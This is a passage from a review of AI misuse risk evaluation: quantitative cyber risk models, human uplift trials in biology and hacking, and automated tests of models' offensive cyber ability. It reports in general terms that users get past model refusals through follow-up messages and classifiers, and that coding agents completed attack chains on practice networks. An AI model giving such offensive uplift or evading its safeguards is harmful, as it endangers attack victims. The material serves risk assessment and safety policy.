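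RAND's scale is simpler than Zhang's, which allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, many of them absurd. But using a single scale means assuming that skill, money, staff and time rise together. Zhang's criminal group is hard to place on RAND's scale because it has five times as many people as the OC2 example and far more money, but less time, and his microbiologist would be even harder to place.

RAND's purpose also limits how far the levels apply to other kinds of attack. Someone who wants a particular company's model has to break into that company, however good its security. An extortionist can look for a weaker victim, so may need much less capacity to succeed.

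Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, uses a matrix that sets the actor's expertise against the type of uplift. Distinguishing types of uplift is useful because a model might teach a beginner to do something new but only save an expert time.

Murray and colleagues separate three types of uplift that could fill such a matrix. Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance that it succeeds without AI. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the number of attacks. Target uplift means that attackers can attack larger or better-defended victims, and it has no simple formula.

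### From a profile to expected harm

An attacker profile can't show how much harm to expect, because it doesn't include how many people fit it or how often they attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, sets out a six-step method for estimating that harm.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. The researchers' example lists give 560 combinations. They remove implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common. In their cyber study they ended up with nine, ranging from OC1 phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to OC5 espionage.
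2. **Break each scenario into factors.** There are four: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk when attackers have no useful AI. The researchers use historical data and case studies, and an expert reviews the figures.
4. **Choose an indicator of AI ability.** In the cyber study they used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws.
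5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts consider a model whose limit is a particular test task, and estimate what each factor would be if attackers had that model. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and then revise them.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible damage.

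The central calculation is a multiplication:

Expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers assume that an attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. In an invented example, an attack has five steps. Four succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds about 3.3% of the time. A model that perfected one of the easy steps would raise this to 3.6%, while a model that raised the hard step from 5% to 20% would raise it to 13%. A developer who knows only that a model is good at "hacking tasks" can't tell which of these increases it would give an attacker.

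The baseline figures depend on the reviewer paying attention, so the researchers tested one reviewer. They sent him twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and he was looking for errors in historical estimates, which are easier to check than forecasts.

An alternative is to estimate the resources an attack takes. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources. They then asked how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. This approach may be better for assessing capable attackers. If a state agency would have succeeded anyway, a model wouldn't change its chance of success, but could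 still halve the work and free its staff to attack someone else.

### Nine cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones. The increase came from different factors in different scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

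The evidence for target uplift was weak. In the ransomware scenarios, where criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies but barely changed for large ones. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more at large sites, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

A language model produced most of these figures. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because it alone required 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

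On the scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, the other eight scenarios may understate the risk.

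Expected damage fell in the two remaining scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder these attackers more than help them. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average wherever the baseline range included very high values. Some of the apparent fall therefore comes from the method, so it is not good evidence that AI hinders spies.

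The researchers made two assumptions that raise the estimates. They gave attackers full access to the AI model's dangerous abilities, because people regularly get around safeguards, and they left out any response by defenders, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. The second assumption builds one side of the dispute over whether AI favours attack or defence into the risk model.

The study's age, however, probably makes its estimate of current risk too low. Its "current" setting corresponds to a model that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The researchers also estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and it was higher still. Attackers with a model like OpenAI's Astra would probably be closer to that second setting.

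Murray and colleagues measure harm as total economic losses across the world in a year, so millions of small frauds count as much as one disaster of the same total cost. Developers' policies and California's law are concerned with the disaster. The researchers say their method probably underestimates rare, extreme outcomes and recommend modelling those separately. A catastrophic misuse evaluation would most need that separate modelling.

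### Bayesian networks and phishing

Murray and colleagues combine their estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects another. Each box has probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks to set the thresholds in developers' policies. They object that companies' thresholds usually aren't tied to specific accounts of how an attack would happen. They want numerical thresholds, so that a developer can tell when a model is approaching one. A network suits this because it can combine test scores with other kinds of evidence, and an analyst can update it as more evidence arrives.

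The case study on phishing covers how AI makes messages more realistic, personalises them, automates the systems behind them and increases their number, and how defenders can use AI against phishing. It is presented as an illustration and does not propose a definitive threshold.

A much smaller network, with invented numbers, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose half of all phishing messages come from criminals who use a capable model. Of their messages, 60% are convincing, compared with 20% of everyone else's. A convincing message fools 10% of recipients, and an unconvincing one fools 1%.

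- With the model, a message succeeds 6.4% of the time (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%).
- Without it, a message succeeds 2.8% of the time (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%).
- Across all messages, the rate is 4.6%.

An analyst can also use the network to reason from an outcome to its likely cause. If a message has fooled someone, the chance that its sender used the model rises from 50% to about 70%, because 3.2 of every 4.6 successes come from senders who used it. This kind of inference is valuable because investigators seldom know whether a criminal used AI. Murray and colleagues simplified their own network in a way that rules out much of this inference. They can calculate an attack's overall chance of success, but not how success at one step changes the odds at another.

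Phishing is a favourable case for the method because criminals send so many messages that researchers can measure how often the messages work. An analyst could draw an equally neat diagram for an attack that has never happened, but would have to ask experts to estimate most of the numbers.

### Counting the attackers

To turn the uplift measured in a human trial into risk, an analyst also needs to know how many people might attack and what share of them would try:

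Added successes = actors × share who try × rise in success rate

All the numbers below are invented, and each actor who tries does so once.

| Group | Actors | Share who try | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill individuals | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04 |
| Expert teams | 10 | 10% | 5% | 6% | 0.01 |

The model adds four times as many expected successes among the low-skill individuals as among the experts. If there were only 100 low-skill individuals, it would add 0.004 among them, less than half as many as among the experts. The low-skill group accounts for more of the added successes only if it has over 250 people. The AI model is the same in every case, so testing it could not reveal which group size is correct.

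The low-skill group's success rate rises fivefold and the experts' rises by a fifth, but the experts gain 25 times as many percentage points. Ranking the two groups also requires the number of actors in each.

Added risk also differs from total risk. With AI, the expected number of successes is 0.06 for the expert teams and 0.05 for the 1,000 individuals. A developer deciding whether to release the model should care most about the individuals, because the model adds more to their expected successes. A police force deciding whom to watch might still put the expert teams first, especially if their attacks would do more damage.

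The formula treats the share of people who try as fixed, but people may be more willing to attack if they expect to succeed. If the share of low-skill individuals who try doubled to 20% once they had the model, the added successes would be 0.09 instead of 0.04. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not capture this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The link is likely to matter if Jackson and colleagues are right that an attack's complexity no longer reveals much about the attacker's skill, now that AI can supply expertise on demand. The pool of possible attackers would then include many people whom earlier estimates left out.

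Luca Righetti (2025), cited by Murray and colleagues, tried a similar conversion for biology. He estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous virus by ten percentage points.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

The weakest inputs to these models are attackers' numbers and intentions. Criminals don't publish how many people they employ or how often they fail. Victims sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can only report attacks they have noticed. Murray and colleagues found that published sources gave widely different values for the same statistic.

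The nine experts in the cyber study did not resolve this. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as they considered more capable models. Estimates of quantities varied more partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One participant's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the participant had overlooked the baseline.

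The method fails for attacks that a given type of attacker never attempts today. Murray and colleagues themselves give the example of unskilled hackers attacking uranium plants. If none do so now, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it gives no useful forecast. This is a serious gap, because the fear behind many thresholds is that AI will let people do things they have never been able to do.

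With inputs this poor, a figure such as "$1.3 billion a year" could make a guess look more reliable than it is. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but they defend publishing them because specific figures let experts find out exactly where they disagree. A claim that AI will "significantly" increase attacks is almost impossible to refute, but if someone predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage stays flat, the prediction looks wrong and experts can find the faulty assumption.

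Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The comparison is limited because criminals, unlike aircraft parts, adapt to defences and the police. They mention a ransomware gang that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. A model of the gang's old method would need replacing.

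Still, the reply seems right on its main point. A developer who releases a model after testing it on novices has made an assumption about how many dangerous novices there are, even if nobody wrote it down. If it is written down, a critic can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision, as with the 250 people above. The critic then needs only a rough idea of the true number to judge whether the decision holds.

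The risk models will be more credible if their forecasts come true. One OC3 scenario implies that ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for security companies to notice. The researchers also hope to register predictions before cyber uplift trials. Even if ransomware attacks rose as forecast, it would be hard to tell whether AI models or criminal methods caused the rise, because both are changing at the same time.

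There is much less evidence to check risk models against in biology. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, but it doesn't show whether attacks are rare because few people want to carry one out or because few can.

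## Trials with human participants

Murray and colleagues had to estimate how much AI helps an attacker by asking experts, or a language model imitating them. An uplift trial measures that help directly by comparing people who have a model with people who don't, although the participants are volunteers rather than attackers.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. If enough people take part, the groups should be about equally able, so a difference in their results too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

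Researchers also set the baseline by choosing what the control group may use. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people experienced in running such trials. Some trials limit the control group to internet searches or other tools without AI, while others give it access to human experts. A model will appear more useful if the control group has only a search engine than if it can consult a virologist.

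Researchers then choose the task, the time limit and the main outcome. Careful researchers publicly register the main outcome before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure a dozen things and report whichever one came out as they had hoped.

Keeping a control group away from AI is harder than keeping patients away from an experimental drug. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests of AI models, lists both problems, along with the risk that participants who know each other will share what they have learned. Participants also know whether they have been given a model, and their expectations of it may affect how they work. Researchers can at least hide each person's group from whoever marks the results.

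Two trials published in 2026 cover biology, and a third covers hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had beginners work in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve at a computer. (The lead researcher, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, is not the Zhang who surveyed developers' policies.) *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

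| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | 57 biology novices: 10 from non-science backgrounds, 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience | 157 people, from novices to those with technical backgrounds |
| Control group | Internet, with AI tools blocked; could read forums but not post | Internet, without AI | No AI tools |
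| AI group | Same internet access, plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off | Internet, plus a range of models with safeguards on | Models from the same three companies, with safeguards on |
| Task | Five laboratory tasks | Eight sets of biology problems | Three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | Eight hours |

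### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether models help beginners acquire the practical skills involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless stand-ins, including a type of virus common in gene therapy. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus make up what they call the core sequence, and success at these three tasks was the main outcome, registered in advance.

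Participants worked alone. They received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the control group. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

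The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

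Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered one because they added it after completion rates turned out to be low.

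A ratio of 1, which would mean that the models made no difference, is well inside the interval, so the trial does not establish that they helped. It does not rule out a benefit either, because the interval also includes 1.4 and 2. Even the effect that the researchers had planned for, slightly more than a doubling, remains possible, though a tripling is unlikely.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in an earlier estimate of epidemic risk that the share of science undergraduates able to make a dangerous virus would rise by ten percentage points. The trial found no such rise but does not rule one out. The top of the interval is a factor of 2.62, which would raise the control group's 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of nearly eleven points.

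Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which is fair for one person in a laboratory but might not be across a large population. For the core sequence, their pooled estimate is that the success rate with AI is 1.32 times the rate without it. If that were right, and the control group's success rate were typical, about 87 of 1,000 beginners given the same laboratory and eight weeks would succeed with AI, compared with 66 without it.

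Other results also suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results all come from the same 153 people, so they do not confirm each other as separate trials would. However, someone who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish in sixteen.

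*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller project that tried out a protocol on volunteers. Based on that trial, the paper gives up on statistical significance and concludes that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than seek a single yes-or-no answer. The step-by-step records that Hong and colleagues kept show the value of this approach. But a developer with a capability threshold must eventually decide whether its model has crossed it, and a detailed description of five people using a chatbot can't show how they would have done without one.

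The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over the design. The trial's precautions protect against bias better than that assurance does. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the experiment ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success, but they did so before anyone could see which group would benefit.

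### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, far above the value of 1 that would mean no difference. The 4.16 is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer. The share of answers that were correct rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

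On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI models scored 27.7%, the control group scored 5.1%, and experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers aimed to give the novices ample time.

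The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. The novices presumably asked poor questions or rejected good answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore understate what someone could get from the same model by copying its answer.

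The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that people add something when a problem is more open-ended. But the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online. Those participants may account for part of the advantage.

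The models made no measurable difference on one long virology problem, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and they suggest that the task therefore became one of reading rather than searching for information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. If their explanation is right, though, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, and an attacker who already has that source would gain less.

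Nearly 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse is too strong, because participants may have had requests refused without mentioning it, and those refusals may have slowed them down.

### Why the results differ

Both biology trials recruited beginners and used models of the same generation, but the one with computer-based problems found a large effect and the one with laboratory tasks found no clear effect. An obvious explanation is that a model can supply the full answer to a computer-based problem, while participants in a laboratory have to produce living cells or a working piece of DNA by hand.

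That explains part of the difference, but it doesn't fully fit the laboratory results. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful manual technique. They did badly at assembling DNA, where participants asked them to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right fragments, and they often made mistakes. So errors in computer work partly held back the AI group.

How participants received their problems may matter more. Zhang and colleagues gave them questions that specialists had written in technical language, ready to put to a model. Participants in the laboratory had to notice that something had gone wrong, work out what to ask and judge whether the reply made sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often lack the knowledge to do any of this. Both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique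 after watching someone do it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. On that view, 4.16 and 1.4 measure different things. The larger figure mostly concerns knowledge and planning, and an attacker would also need to troubleshoot, carry out the work and recover from failure.

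### RAND's cyber trial and its re-test

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as chatbots. Participants attempted three chains of tasks that covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody succeeded on the harder chains, with or without AI, so these provided very little evidence about uplift.

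AI raised the share of participants who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. This pattern would support the common worry about unskilled attackers, but the evidence is limited because dividing the 157 participants by both skill and access to AI leaves each group small.

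Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. A model could therefore increase the number of people who get started even if it never completes an attack for anyone. Murray and colleagues treated the number of attackers as a separate factor from the chance of success. A trial that records only completed attacks would miss an increase in the number of people who get started.

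RAND published these findings on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands itself, looks at the results and tries again. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

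They say the re-test reflects AI as of April 2026. The conclusion that AI gave little help with these exercises was therefore out of date before RAND published it.

The re-test does not measure uplift, because it had no participants and no control group. It also used newer models and ran them as agents, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves. Some of the improvement may have come from the agent software rather than the newer models, in which case the 2025 trial underestimated what attackers could get from the models of its own time. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

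Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, since the prompts required little knowledge, but cybersecurity researchers typed them and noticed when the agent was stuck. In the earlier trial, half of the people with AI had met a refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get past it. A beginner might give up at that point. A trial that gave agents to real novices would settle the question, and it would take little time because the agents work quickly.

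The targets in these exercises did not respond to the attacks. Sperisen and colleagues accept that AI may also be helping defenders, and they want future tests to include people or systems that detect and respond to intruders.

### How long a trial's results last

Hong and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2025, so their results may also be out of date. There appears to be no published trial of novices using 2026 models in a physical laboratory. The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work therefore concerns models more than a year old.

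The laboratory results may stay valid for longer than the cyber ones, because a better model doesn't make cells grow faster and someone still has to do the work by hand. But the 2025 models failed noticeably at sequence analysis, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. If those errors were the main obstacle to assembling DNA, a repeat of the trial could have quite different results.

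The models used in a trial can change while it is being prepared or run. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 in the seventh week, so they measured the effect of access to the best available models rather than to any particular one. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse far more requests while the researcher's team was preparing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

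A developer can rerun an automated test on a new model in an afternoon, but researchers who want to repeat a trial have to recruit another group of people, most of whom will have used AI more by then. In the interviews, one expert separated two questions that readers often confuse: how well people do with AI now, and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they had learned to use it. A trial answers the first question, but a company deciding whether to make a model permanently available for download needs an answer to the second.

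Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model, and that policymakers rely on several studies with different designs. These measures would make results easier to interpret, but a rigorous trial of a long task can still take more than a year from design to publication.

### Whether the volunteers match the policies

About half of the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological sciences, about a third from other sciences or engineering, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere. OpenAI defines a "novice" as someone with a basic relevant technical background. The first group would qualify, the second might, and the third would not. The average effect of AI across all three groups could therefore be smaller or larger than its effect on novices as OpenAI defines them. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that experience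 in biology changed the effect of AI on the task of growing cells, but the numbers were so small that they could easily have missed a difference.

Zhang and colleagues instead split their tasks between two groups. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered six of the eight sets of problems, and 47 people with science backgrounds did the two that involved programming. The striking scores on virology questions therefore come from people with less training than the novices described in OpenAI's or Anthropic's policies. Each of the ten worked with a model on some tasks and without one on others, so their own ability can't explain the difference. But ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general, especially as some participants in the study had already worked on testing AI models.

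Trial participants match the assumed attackers even less closely in cyber. The RAND trial is fairly direct evidence about the attackers of low or moderate skill that Microsoft and Amazon describe. But OpenAI's main cyber thresholds and Anthropic's policy do not specify the attacker's skill, so researchers could not choose participants to match it.

None of the three trials recruited practising biologists or professional hackers for its AI group. The laboratory trial in particular can't show how much a model helps experts, even though several policies have a separate threshold for them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a small gain could still matter more in absolute terms.

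### What volunteers cannot stand in for

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students and professionals whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Most of the participants who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for doing well. The researchers give this as a reason to think the control group did not cheat, but it also suggests that nobody tried very hard. Paskov and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a large reward makes volunteers more like determined attackers but also gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly.

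It is unclear whether volunteers do better or worse than attackers would. An attacker may care far more about succeeding, but has to work in secret, with poor equipment and the risk of arrest, while the volunteers had a safe, fully stocked laboratory.

Persistence is easier to compare. Participants who attended every session of the laboratory trial spent 156 hours there, and the researchers did not allow them to study the subject at home. A real attacker could read every evening and continue for a year. RAND's participants had eight hours, while the criminal group in Zhang's taxonomy has between a day and a week. With more time, people without AI might catch up, in which case a short trial exaggerates the uplift, or the AI group's early advantage might lead to more completed attacks.

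Trials are worst at representing attackers who work in teams. Anthropic's policy refers to relatively small teams and Meta's to small cells, but Hong and colleagues had everyone work alone and blocked email and messaging. They had a good statistical reason, since participants who help each other may pass the model's advice to the control group. But a team can divide the work, and one member who is good with AI can use it on behalf of the others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that organised groups are better able than individuals to act on information because they can pool skills and equipment. Researchers could assign whole teams to each condition, but a trial with 150 teams of five would need 750 people.

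Skill with AI varied widely among the volunteers. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training beforehand, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, even though a photograph of a failing experiment can be very informative. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This could mean that the models had little more to offer, or that the participants were asking the wrong questions.

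Evidence from hacking competitions favours the second possibility. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages that competitors sent to an AI assistant. Experts wrote more detailed prompts and got better results than novices. Many teams that had planned to work alongside the assistant handed it whole tasks under pressure. If agents can complete those tasks unaided, as they did in RAND's re-test, the user's skill will matter less, and we will learn less about attackers from trials that measure how well people use a chatbot.

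No ethics board would let researchers teach volunteers to make a weapon, so Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and simplified some of the work. They also provided the materials and the laboratory, and tested the skills separately rather than asking anyone to complete the entire process. They warn that their results do not show whether participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project by themselves. A model might help a great deal with these untested stages, or an attacker might fail at them even with its help. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on others.

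Publication raises a similar difficulty. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the laboratory trial before authorising its release. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee complained that when companies report trials alongside a new model, readers often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving the full details to vetted readers and a safer summary to everyone else. The public summary could include the time allowed and the type of task without helping an attacker.

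## Tests of models alone and the release decisions based on them

Human trials take too long for every release, so developers rely mostly on automated tests and expert red-teaming. In an automated test, the tester defines the assumed attacker by choosing the model's tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and whether its safeguards are on.

### Budgets, attempts and safeguards

A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, showed how much a model's measured hacking ability depends on its budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The study used METR's time-horizon method, in which researchers record how long human experts take over each task, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers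 find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, they take about ten months to grow from 3.1 hours to 10.5, so a tester who stopped at two million tokens would have underestimated the model by that much progress.

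Some of the gain may have come from second attempts rather than more tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a brief summary of the study, indicates that the researchers reran the tasks the model had failed. If so, the model had both another try at those tasks and more tokens. This hardly matters for judging risk, because an attacker who fails can also try again and spend more.

Even the larger budget is inexpensive. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique of one of Anthropic's risk judgements, gives a price of $50 per million tokens for a recent Anthropic model. At that price, ten million tokens would cost $500, which is within the lowest of the five financial tiers in Zhang's taxonomy. Spending the same on each of a thousand targets would come to $500,000, which the small criminal group in his example might just be able to afford.

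Evaluators also choose how many attempts a model gets at each task. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes Peters's June 2025 study, which allowed one attempt per task and found that the best model had a horizon of only six minutes. A single attempt represents an attacker who gives up at the first failure. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the tasks and methods also differ, so the increase from six minutes to three hours can't be attributed to better models alone.

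Testers also choose how reliable the model must be. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported time horizons at 80% reliability as well as 50%. A model that succeeds half the time may be enough for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, but an attacker whom defenders will lock out after the first failure needs a more reliable one.

Safeguards can affect test scores more than any of these settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model with the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that screen requests for risky subjects. When they detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in cyber tests, while Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, scores far higher at developing exploits. Testing Fable 5 assumes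 an attacker who can't get past the classifiers, whereas testing Mythos 5 assumes one who has got past them or stolen the weights.

### Practice networks without defenders

AISI runs its own horizon tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public over cybersecurity concerns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks within the token limit. Without that limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable horizon, because the method needs some tasks that models fail.

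Cyber ranges are harder. In one called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

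With only ten attempts, a gap between three successes and six could easily arise by chance, so these results don't establish that the later version was better. But both versions could complete the whole attack without help, which matters more for a capability threshold.

The ranges favour the attacker in two ways. The model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already stolen or bought a password, and no active defender tries to stop it. AISI cautions that the results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

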